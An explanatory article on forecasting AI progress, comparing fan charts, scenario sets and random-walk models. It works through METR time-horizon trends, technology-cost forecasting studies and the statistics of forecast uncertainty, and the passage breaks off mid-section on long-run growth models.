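# Fan charts and scenario sets as ways of forecasting AI development

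## What fan charts, scenario sets and random walks are

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) several years ahead often take one of two forms. A fan chart extends a past series into the future with bands of stated probability that widen over time. A scenario set is a small number of distinct, internally consistent accounts of the future that readers are meant to consider together. Central banks, demographers and oil companies used one or both long before AI forecasters did. The two forms help readers in different ways to judge whether a year of faster-than-expected AI progress is a reason to expect faster growth in later years.

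Suppose someone asks how capable AI will be at the end of 2030. A fan chart needs a single number to plot, and a common choice is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They put the horizon of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Extending those figures to December 2030 gives a crude fan. Its central line ends near 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, with the lower edge near 750 hours and the upper edge near 11,000, more than five years of work.

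The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) answers the same question with five scenarios, grouped by how fast AI improves. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, but in "Open Frontier" many more people adopt it and security measures struggle to contain the harm. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues until AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. Humans remain involved in most work in the first but not in the second. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and developers neglect safety as they race one another. The crude fan gives a rough range of possible levels without explaining what would lead to any of them. The five scenarios describe which developments go together, but readers have to guess how likely each scenario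 is.

### The time horizon

To measure a horizon, METR's researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Kwa and colleagues used

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes people, $h$ is the agent's horizon, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. A task with $t = h$ therefore has an even chance of success.

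A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a program can mark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that the tasks it can manage in real, messier research work are far shorter, and that the gap is growing. A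 forecast of time horizons predicts performance on this benchmark and is only indirectly a forecast of AI's usefulness.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The doubling time can be trusted more than the horizons themselves, because if the sampled tasks happen to be easy for machines, every model's horizon comes out too long but the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor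 of 2.3 either way.

### Reading a fan chart

The Bank of England, which no longer uses fan charts, published its first in February 1996. Until then it had drawn a single central path for inflation inside a shaded area that extended one average past forecast error above and below the path. Britton, Fisher and Whitley, who worked at the Bank, wrote in *The Inflation Report projections* (1998) that readers often mistook the edges of this area for upper and lower bounds, although inflation could be expected to fall outside them almost half the time. The fan chart had a deep red central band that held 10% of the probability. Each pair of paler bands around it added another 10%, up to 90%, leaving a 10% chance that inflation would fall outside the coloured bands.

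Along a vertical line drawn through a fan chart at one date, the bands show the probability distribution of the quantity on that date. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reports a forecast that amounts to one such line, made in January 2026 by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. Cotra's median for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a figure below about 15 hours (the 20th percentile) and a one-in-five chance of a figure above about 40 (the 80th percentile).

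The median has equal probability on either side. The mode, or modal outcome, is the most likely value, and it differs from the median when the risks are lopsided. In 1997 several British building societies became banks and paid windfalls to their customers. The Bank of England thought it most likely that people would spend only a little of the money in the first year, but it thought a higher amount much more likely than a lower one. The median therefore lay above the mode, and the Bank drew its central projection at the mode. Anyone who read that line as the median would have underestimated the chance of an outcome above it. The Bank's fans were also conditional forecasts, which give ranges on the assumption that some stated event or driver holds. In this case, the Bank assumed that short-term interest rates would stay unchanged throughout.

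Many AI forecasts turn the question on its side and ask when AI will reach a given level. Kwa and colleagues did so for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. On a fan chart this is a horizontal cut at a fixed height, where Cotra's forecast is a vertical cut at a fixed date. For a quantity that never falls, such as the longest horizon any model has yet reached, one can translate between them. If $X_t$ is the level at date $t$ and $T$ the date when it first reaches $c$, then

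$$P(T \le t) = P(X_t \ge c).$$

The arrival date depends heavily on the choice of $c$. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An arrival date also leaves out what happens after the crossing, so a trend that is about to stall and one that is about to accelerate can have the same arrival date.

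### Scenarios, drivers and paths

A scenario describes a path, meaning one complete course of events or of a quantity over time, and the reasons for it. The reasons are drivers, which are causes that speed or slow AI progress, such as compute (the computing power available for training and running models), investment, algorithms, or AI's own contribution to research. *Scenario forecasting*, in the OTexts forecasting textbook, describes building scenarios from all the possible drivers, their relative impacts and the interactions between them, and notes that each scenario may have a low probability.

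Scenario planning owes much to the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack and Edward Newland developed it in the early 1970s by adapting an approach of the American strategist Herman Kahn. Wack complained in *Scenarios* (1985) that ordinary forecasts work while tomorrow resembles today but fail at the large shifts, when managers need them most. He saw little use in scenarios that only put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel. He thought a useful set had to separate what was uncertain from "predetermined" events, which have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which we can be sure that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that.

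Published sets of AI scenarios differ in how they treat likelihood. Exploratory sets present their scenarios only as plausible. The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside its scope and adds that the real future will mix elements of all five of its scenarios, so one could not simply divide 100% probability among them. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) likewise judges it plausible that progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate.

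Other scenario sets include probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the age of AI* (2026) describes three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in the speed of progress, and gives the slowest, a plateau, a 5% probability. Separating scenarios by a single driver or outcome makes it possible to assign such probabilities, but the scenarios are less detailed.

Some forecasters write a single detailed scenario instead of a set and offer it as a likely course of events. The best-known AI example is *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project. Detail lets readers check whether each event could plausibly cause the next, but it also gives them more to reject. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that people who hear one story of disaster usually think of a fix for one step in it and dismiss the worry altogether, when they should ask what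 share of all possible scenarios ends well.

### Random walks and lasting differences

A random walk with drift grows by a fixed average amount each period plus an independent shock, and all the shocks accumulate. For example, suppose the longest time horizon starts at one hour and a coin toss decides each year's growth, with heads giving three doublings and tails giving one. The drift is then two doublings a year. After four years the horizon may be anywhere from 16 hours (four tails) to 4,096 hours (four heads), with 256 hours the most likely result. If the first toss is heads, the horizon is one doubling ahead of schedule, and the process has no tendency to return to its earlier path. Expected growth in the remaining years is still two doublings a year, so the forecast for year four rises from eight doublings to nine, or 512 hours.

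In a second version of the game, a single coin toss at the start sets the result for all four years. The uncertainty is now about a lasting growth rate, so a path that starts fast tends to stay fast. Three doublings in the first year now mean twelve by the fourth, or 4,096 hours. That is eight times the right forecast in the first game after the same first-year result.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the random walk for the logarithm $y_t$ of a technology's cost as

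$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t,$$

with drift $\mu$ and independent shocks $n_t$. They set it against the older practice of fitting a straight line, $y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t$, in which each year's error $e_t$ passes and the series returns to its line. So a lead over the forecast can fade, persist at the same size, or widen, depending on the process behind it. Statisticians look for the difference in serial correlation, the degree to which a departure from the forecast in one period goes with a departure in the same direction in later periods. It is zero for the yearly growth in the game with four tosses and complete in the game with one.

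A vertical slice of a fan chart shows where paths may be on a given date but not how they got there, so it can't show what produced the spread. The spread in the crude 2030 fan at the start of this section came entirely from lasting differences, because each edge assumed one doubling time for more than five years. A reader could not work that out from the fan's three final numbers.

### The random-walk reading

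Reading a forecast as a random walk means treating departures from the trend as independent accidents that have no lasting cause and give no information about later growth. Someone who reads a chart this way may still move the whole fan up after a good year, as in the game with four tosses, but they don't change its slope.

This is often sensible. Farmer and Lafond accept that each year's rise or fall in a technology's cost has particular causes. They still forecast the costs of 53 technologies from past data alone, and found that a random walk with drift did better on average than a fixed line, especially over short periods. Their fuller model allows neighbouring shocks to be correlated, because this fit the data better. Some surprises are measurement errors, which deserve even less weight than true shocks.

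This reading is harder to apply to AI because several of the drivers of AI progress are known and can last for years. Kwa and colleagues expected that training models to act as agents, and later automating AI research, would if anything steepen the trend, and thought that limits on compute growth could flatten it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. This forecast depends on a cause that starts and ends, which a series of coin tosses doesn't have. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, which is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown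 had not yet appeared.

AI's contribution to its own development could last longer, since better models may speed up work on their successors. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

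Cotra's forecast is an example of rejecting the random-walk reading. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the growth rate behind Cotra's January median, the horizon would then have reached roughly 45 hours by December. Cotra instead guessed more than 100, taking the result as a sign that growth had sped up and would stay faster. Cotra also suspected that very long tasks break down into shorter ones that AI agents can divide among themselves. This was a large inference from one noisy measurement, whose 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, but on a different and harder set of tasks, so that figure cannot settle whether the inference was right.

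## How a fan chart is computed from a past trend

To compute a fan chart, a forecaster needs a past series, an estimate of how fast it grows, and a model of how it departs from that growth. The model of departures determines how wide the bands are and how much one surprising year should change the forecast.

Take a made-up series of AI time horizons that stands at one hour today and grew by 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 3 doublings in the past six years. Counting in doublings means working with logarithms, which turn steady exponential growth into a straight line. The average is two doublings a year, so four more years bring eight doublings, or 256 hours. Farmer and Lafond estimate the growth rate of a technology's cost in the same way, as the mean of the $m$ most recent yearly changes in its logarithm $y$:

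$$\hat\mu = \frac{y_t - y_{t-m}}{m}.$$

The fan's slope depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out. An unusual final measurement therefore changes both the fan's starting point and its slope.

The central line is a median when the chart is converted back into hours. The mean is higher because a path that ends two doublings ahead of a 256-hour median reaches 1,024 hours, which is 768 above it, while a path two doublings behind reaches 64 hours, which is only 192 below it.

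### Passing noise and accumulating shocks

The bands depend on how the forecaster explains the uneven growth in the example. One explanation is that the trend line is fixed and noise moves the horizon off it for only a year at a time. If the horizon is one doubling above the line this year, the forecaster then expects it to return to the line next year, which means unusually slow growth in between. Noise adds only one year's error to the forecast, no matter how far ahead it reaches.

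In a random walk with drift $\mu$ and yearly shocks $n_t$, the series stands at $y_0 + \mu + n_1$ after one year, at $y_0 + 2\mu + n_1 + n_2$ after two, and after $t$ years at

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i.$$

The yearly shocks accumulate permanently. If they are independent and each has variance $K^2$, their total variance after $\tau$ years is $K^2\tau$, so the width of the bands grows with the square root of time.

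### The width of the bands

Future shocks would be the only source of error if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. In practice the forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu\tau$, while the outcome will be $y_t + \mu\tau$ plus the shocks of those years. The error is the difference between the two:

$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i.$$

The estimate $\hat\mu$ equals the true rate plus the average of the $m$ past shocks, so its variance is $K^2/m$. Multiplying the error in the rate by $\tau$ years multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

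$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathcal{E}) = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The error in the estimated growth rate accounts for a share $\tau/(\tau + m)$ of this variance. With six past changes, that is 40% at four years ahead and 62.5% at ten. The share exceeds one half once the forecast period is longer than the past record. This error persists from year to year, so if the true rate is higher than the estimate, the actual path will tend to move further above the forecast each year. The fan includes this error even if the forecaster assumes that all shocks are independent.

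The size of the shocks, $K$, is also an estimate, about 0.9 doublings in the example, and it is based on only six observations. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. Having to estimate $K$ raises the expected squared error, measured against the estimated $K$, by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, or five thirds when $m$ is six. The 80% band at four years then runs from 24 to about 2,700 hours. Treating the growth rate as known would have given a band from 41 to 1,600 hours.

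Suppose the next year brings four doublings instead of two. A forecaster who treats the surprise as an accident keeps the slope at two doublings a year and still expects 1,024 hours at the original target date. Recalculating the average over all seven years raises the slope to 2.29 and the forecast to about 1,860 hours. If growth had permanently risen to four doublings a year, the right forecast would be 65,536 hours. Recomputing the fan each year therefore adds part of each surprise to the slope, but only a seventh in this example, and less as the record gets longer.

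### Shocks that carry over

Farmer and Lafond found that independent shocks made the bands too narrow for real technologies. Their correction lets part of each shock $v_t$ return in the following year:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}.$$

Neighbouring shocks now reinforce one another more often than they cancel. Let $A$ stand for the bracket in the earlier formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, and $K^2$ still for the variance of a yearly change. The variance of the forecast error becomes

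$$K^2\left[A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\,A - 1\right)\right],$$

which reduces to $K^2A$, as before, when $\theta$ is zero. They settled on $\theta = 0.63$, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's growth and the next. For a four-year forecast from six past changes, it raises the variance by about 60%.

This persistence is weak, because a good year is a reason to expect a better next year but gives no information about the year after that. Some of the correlation may come from averaging rather than from the technologies, since many of the figures are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk produces correlated changes. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. A weighted average of the values they estimated for individual technologies was only 0.25.

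### Tests on past technology costs

For their tests, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and milk production, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They went back to each possible date, estimated the growth rate from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. When the model assumed independent shocks, it predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones. With $\theta = 0.63$, the predicted errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the real ones did. Beyond 11 years, costs seemed to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though there was less data for those years.

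Some of the series had clear breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond found these neither large nor common enough to ruin forecasts that ignored the details of each technology's history. Forecasts based on longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested, also had smaller errors, as one would expect if growth rates were fairly stable. Knowing a technology's history doesn't guarantee a better forecast. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

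The choice of technologies weakens this case. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which nobody could have done at the time of the forecasts. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The tests are good evidence of how far improving technologies stray from their trends, but much weaker evidence of whether a new technology will keep improving.

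Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested whether adding a driver improves forecasts in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* For 51 products and technologies, they made the yearly change in cost depend on growth in cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. Even with the true future production figures, the forecasts were about as accurate as those from time alone, because production had mostly grown at a steady exponential rate and the two methods give the same answer when a driver grows steadily. The version with production is still useful for conditional forecasts, such as how the price would change if a government paid for faster deployment. By the same reasoning, a forecast of AI based on compute will look much like a plain trend until the growth rate of compute changes.

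### An extrapolation of AI capability

A trend forecast of AI needs a long series, but models reach the top of most benchmarks within months or a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model with capability $C$ scores

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big)$$

on a benchmark of difficulty $D$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons and $\alpha$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Many models had taken several of the same benchmarks, so 1,324 scores from 179 models were enough to estimate every capability and difficulty together. Release dates played no part in the fit. When Ho and colleagues then plotted the best models against time, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between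 GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

To make the units easier to interpret, they related them to METR's time horizons. A year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, doubling it roughly every four months. Extending the trend for three years gave a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their conversion formula implies weeks of 168 hours, so 17 weeks is nearly 2,900 hours, or almost a year and a half of one person's work.

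Both ends of that interval can be calculated by adding three years of growth, at either 0.45 or 0.67 units a year, to GPT-5's score of 2.65 and converting the result into hours. The interval's width therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about the growth rate, with no allowance for future shocks or error in the conversion. The same calculation at the central rate gives about eight weeks, while the published central figure is 17 weeks, so the published figure probably starts from a higher point.

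The trend has held up well so far. The calculation from GPT-5's score implies a horizon of about 27 hours in November 2026, the same as the longest that Kinniment and colleagues reported. The match must be partly luck, because METR had by then moved to harder tasks. For February, the calculation gives about six hours, half of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the latest rate METR has reported, they will reach about 2,300 hours by October 2028. That is between 13 and 14 weeks of 168 hours each, well inside the interval.

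### When the growth rate changes

Ho and colleagues warned that their extrapolation leaves out the drivers of the trend, such as compute and AI's contribution to research. The rate had probably changed once already. When they fitted a line with one bend, the best fit had the bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Both rates lie outside the 95% interval for the single straight line. Over three years, growth of 0.69 instead of 0.55 makes the final horizon nearly five times as long.

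Ho and colleagues also checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The old trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. They chose the date to make the forecast look as bad as possible, so the small error supports extrapolating a trend one year ahead.

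Distinguishing a new growth rate from chance variation takes time. Ho and colleagues simulated AI progress that suddenly doubled in speed, and with moderate noise their method detected the change within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it as an alarm that prompts a search for other evidence.

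METR's study of Anthropic was one such search, and it found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It added that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later change look bigger than it was.

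Mowshowitz points out that the results of public models could also be explained by a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. A single jump and a lasting acceleration call for different fans, because only the acceleration changes the slope. Outsiders could not easily have chosen between the two from public data, since only the results from Anthropic's unreleased models made the single jump hard to defend. Close observers were surprised too, including METR's own team and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

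### When the measure changes

Extrapolation also requires the quantity on the vertical axis to mean the same thing throughout. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks and recalculated the trend. The doubling time stayed at about 196 days over the whole record but fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023. Only the measurement had changed, yet over four years the faster rate makes the forecast time horizon five times as long as the slower rate would. METR also acknowledged that even the revised set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, so the estimates were weakest for those models, which matter most to a forecast.

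Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the time it takes people. They reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated the relationship from the data. Difficulty rose steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

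Nguyen and Fithian's results don't overturn the exponential trend. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled it, the values nearly matched METR's horizons. But they see no reason why the steady relationship between task length and difficulty should hold for tasks longer than those in the current set, which take people up to 30 hours. If AI keeps improving at its usual pace, measured horizons will shoot up if difficulty again rises more slowly with length somewhere beyond a day, and stall if it rises more quickly. A forecaster could mistake either result for a change in what drives AI progress.

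Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that they involve no cooperation or competition with other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. METR's November update added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

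OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks of around three hours or a little less, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. They were still improving rapidly, since by October they succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. Naam finds that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. So the forecast depends on the kind of work and how reliable the AI has to be, as well as on the trend.

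### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Few computed fan charts for AI are old enough to test, but in a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people gave forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared their median forecasts with the results. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024.

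| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The worst miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons that some respondents gave and suspects that many ignored the existing trend because the benchmark seemed hard, or expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. The other five medians were fairly close, but these successes are not independent, because benchmark scores tend to rise together as models improve. A reader also cannot judge from a median whether the bands around it would have been the right width.

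The revenue forecast was a clearer failure. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, while revenue grew 4.8 times. Even from the correct starting figure, their growth rates would have given at most $19.2 billion.

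A one-year forecast is an easy test for extrapolation. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula for independent shocks, when the growth rate is estimated from six past changes, error in that estimate makes up a seventh of the forecast variance at one year and almost half at five years.

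## Why the same fan can stand for different kinds of path

The bands of a computed fan combine accumulated shocks with error in the estimated growth rate, and the finished chart doesn't show how much each contributes. Two forecasters who disagree about which source matters can therefore publish identical charts, but they will draw very different lessons from the first year's result.

### Two processes with one fan

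Suppose both forecasters count the growth of AI time horizons in doublings from today's level, and both expect three doublings a year, or one every four months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's task results, estimated a doubling time close to that, 4.3 months, assuming steady exponential growth.

One forecaster believes in process A, in which progress has a constant rate $g$ that nobody knows yet. The forecaster's distribution for $g$ is normal, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.75. After $t$ years the horizon has grown by

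$$X_t = g\,t$$

doublings, with a standard deviation of $0.75t$.

The other forecaster believes in process B, a random walk in which every year brings three doublings plus an independent shock:

$$X_t = 3t + \sum_{i=1}^{t} n_i.$$

The spread matches A's at every date only if the variances of the first $t$ shocks add up to $0.75^2t^2$. The first $t$ odd numbers add up to $t^2$, so the shock in year $i$ must have a variance of $0.75^2(2i-1)$, which grows from year to year.

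| Year | Mean growth so far, A and B | Standard deviation of that year's shock in B | Standard deviation of growth so far, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.98 | 3.00 |

All these distributions are normal, so the two fans match in every band. The processes differ in how the levels at different dates are related. In A, the level after one year fixes the level after four, and the correlation between them is 1. In B, the two levels share only the first year's shock, so their covariance is $0.75^2$. Dividing this by the two standard deviations, 0.75 and 3, gives a correlation of 0.25. A fan shows the spread at each date but not the correlation between dates.

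### After a surprising first year

Now suppose the first year brings 3.75 doublings, one standard deviation more than expected. Under A, this reveals the rate for every later year, so the forecast for year four rises from 12 doublings to 15, with no uncertainty left. Under B, the extra 0.75 carries forward, so the forecast rises to 12.75, with a standard deviation of 2.9 from the three shocks still to come. In hours, the forecast under A is nearly five times as long as under B. Before the year began, both forecasters saw a 25% chance of at least 14 doublings by year four. That chance is now 100% under A and 33% under B.

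Both forecasts come from the same formula, in which $\rho$ is the correlation between the levels in years one and four:

$$E[X_4 \mid X_1] = 12 + 4\rho\,(X_1 - 3).$$

The remaining standard deviation is $3\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The fan gives every number in these two expressions except $\rho$, which can take values other than 1 and 0.25. For example, a forecaster who thinks that half of the first year's variance comes from a lasting rate and half from a fresh shock can choose the later shocks so that the fan stays the same. The correlation is then 0.625 and the new forecast is about 13.9 doublings.

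The first year's result, however extreme, cannot show whether A or B is at work, because each possible result is as likely under A as under B. The second year provides the first test, because under A it must bring exactly 3.75 doublings again, while under B it would come within a quarter of a doubling of that figure only 13% of the time. Real measurements of time horizons are noisy, so telling A from B would take longer in practice.

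Progress also stays fast more often under A than under B. Growth exceeds three doublings in each of the four years half the time under A, but only one time in sixteen under B. Staying above the fan's central line is easier than growing fast every year, because a lead lasts until later bad years cancel it. Under B, a path that is ahead after one year has a 58% chance of being ahead after four, compared with about 67% if the shocks were the same size every year. Several years above the central line are therefore weak evidence of a lasting cause, while repeated fast growth is much better evidence.

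A similar problem arises when there is more than one arrival date. Suppose a government plans to act when horizons have doubled 6 times and wants to be ready before they have doubled 12 times. From the fan, it would expect each set of 6 doublings to take about two years. If the first 6 take only 1.6 years, the next 6 will also take 1.6 years under A, but about two years under B. The fan gives the odds for each date separately, so the government cannot work out from it how much warning the first date provides.

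Process B's growing shocks can also make the level fall, and growth in the fourth year has a 6.5% chance of being negative. Some paths will cross a threshold and drop back below it before the date of the vertical slice, so the chance of having reached the threshold by then is higher than the slice implies. The longest horizon that any model has reached can't fall, so B can only approximate that measure.

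### What the width can reveal

If B's shocks stayed at 0.75 doublings, the standard deviation of the total would grow only with the square root of time, to 1.06 doublings after two years and 1.50 after four, when B's fan would be half as wide as A's. A fan that widens in proportion to time therefore suggests an uncertain growth rate, and one that widens with the square root of time suggests independent shocks of constant size.

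The fan's shape is only a clue to the kind of path, as B shows. A forecaster might well use growing shocks because the training methods and laws of 2030 are harder to foresee than next year's. Farmer and Lafond point out that a fan can widen even faster than in proportion to time if the growth rate itself wanders. They had thought such strong persistence plausible for technology costs, but did not pursue the idea because a random walk with correlated shocks already matched the growth of their forecast errors.

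The clue is easier to see in forecasts of average growth. If shocks are independent, good and bad years cancel, and the range for the average narrows as the period gets longer. If the growth rate is fixed but uncertain, the range stays the same width, and if the rate drifts over time, the range widens. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) found patterns close to all three in postwar US data. The table gives its 67% ranges for average yearly growth.

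| Series | Next 10 years | Next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 1.1% to 3.0% | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Total factor productivity | 0.3% to 1.8% | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| Population | 0.6% to 1.0% | 0.4% to 1.2% |

The range for output per person shrinks by about half, roughly as the square-root rule predicts. The range for productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) changes little, and the range for population doubles. These widths are informative because Müller and Watson estimated persistence from the data and used that estimate to set them. If forecasters choose the widths by judgement, the fan's shape shows only their assumptions.

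### What long economic records can settle

Müller and Watson describe persistence with a single number, $d$. When $d$ is 0, shocks to growth soon pass and the level of output follows a random walk with drift. When $d$ is 1, the growth rate itself follows a random walk. When $d$ is negative, output moves back towards its old trend line. Their forecasts for American output per person started in 2014, a few years after a deep recession, and the value of $d$ determined how that recession affected them. With $d$ at 0, the most likely future growth rate was the historical average. With a positive $d$, it was lower, because slow growth would partly persist. With $d$ at −0.4, it was higher, because output had to grow faster than average to return to its earlier path.

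The data did not show which of these responses was right, because values of $d$ from −0.4 to 0.2 all fitted the record of output per person reasonably well. Müller and Watson concluded that much of the uncertainty about the next 25 years came from not knowing $d$.

They also tested how much wrongly assuming $d = 0$ reduces the accuracy of forecast ranges. There are too few long forecasts of national economies for a good test, so they used a year of daily financial data to forecast the average over the following six months. For stock returns, which have little persistence, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 88%. For the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, which is highly persistent, they contained 24%. Wider ranges that allowed for many kinds of persistence contained 85%.

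The size of the slow changes in growth is just as hard to estimate. For its first estimates of the economic damage from carbon emissions, the US government used five judgemental scenarios of world economic growth. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, built a probability model for the same purpose from records of 113 countries going back as far as 1900. At its centre is a common global trend $f_t$, whose yearly growth has a slowly changing part $m_t$ and a passing part $u_t$:

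$$f_t - f_{t-1} = m_t + u_t, \qquad m_t = (1-\rho_m)\,\mu + \rho_m m_{t-1} + e_t.$$

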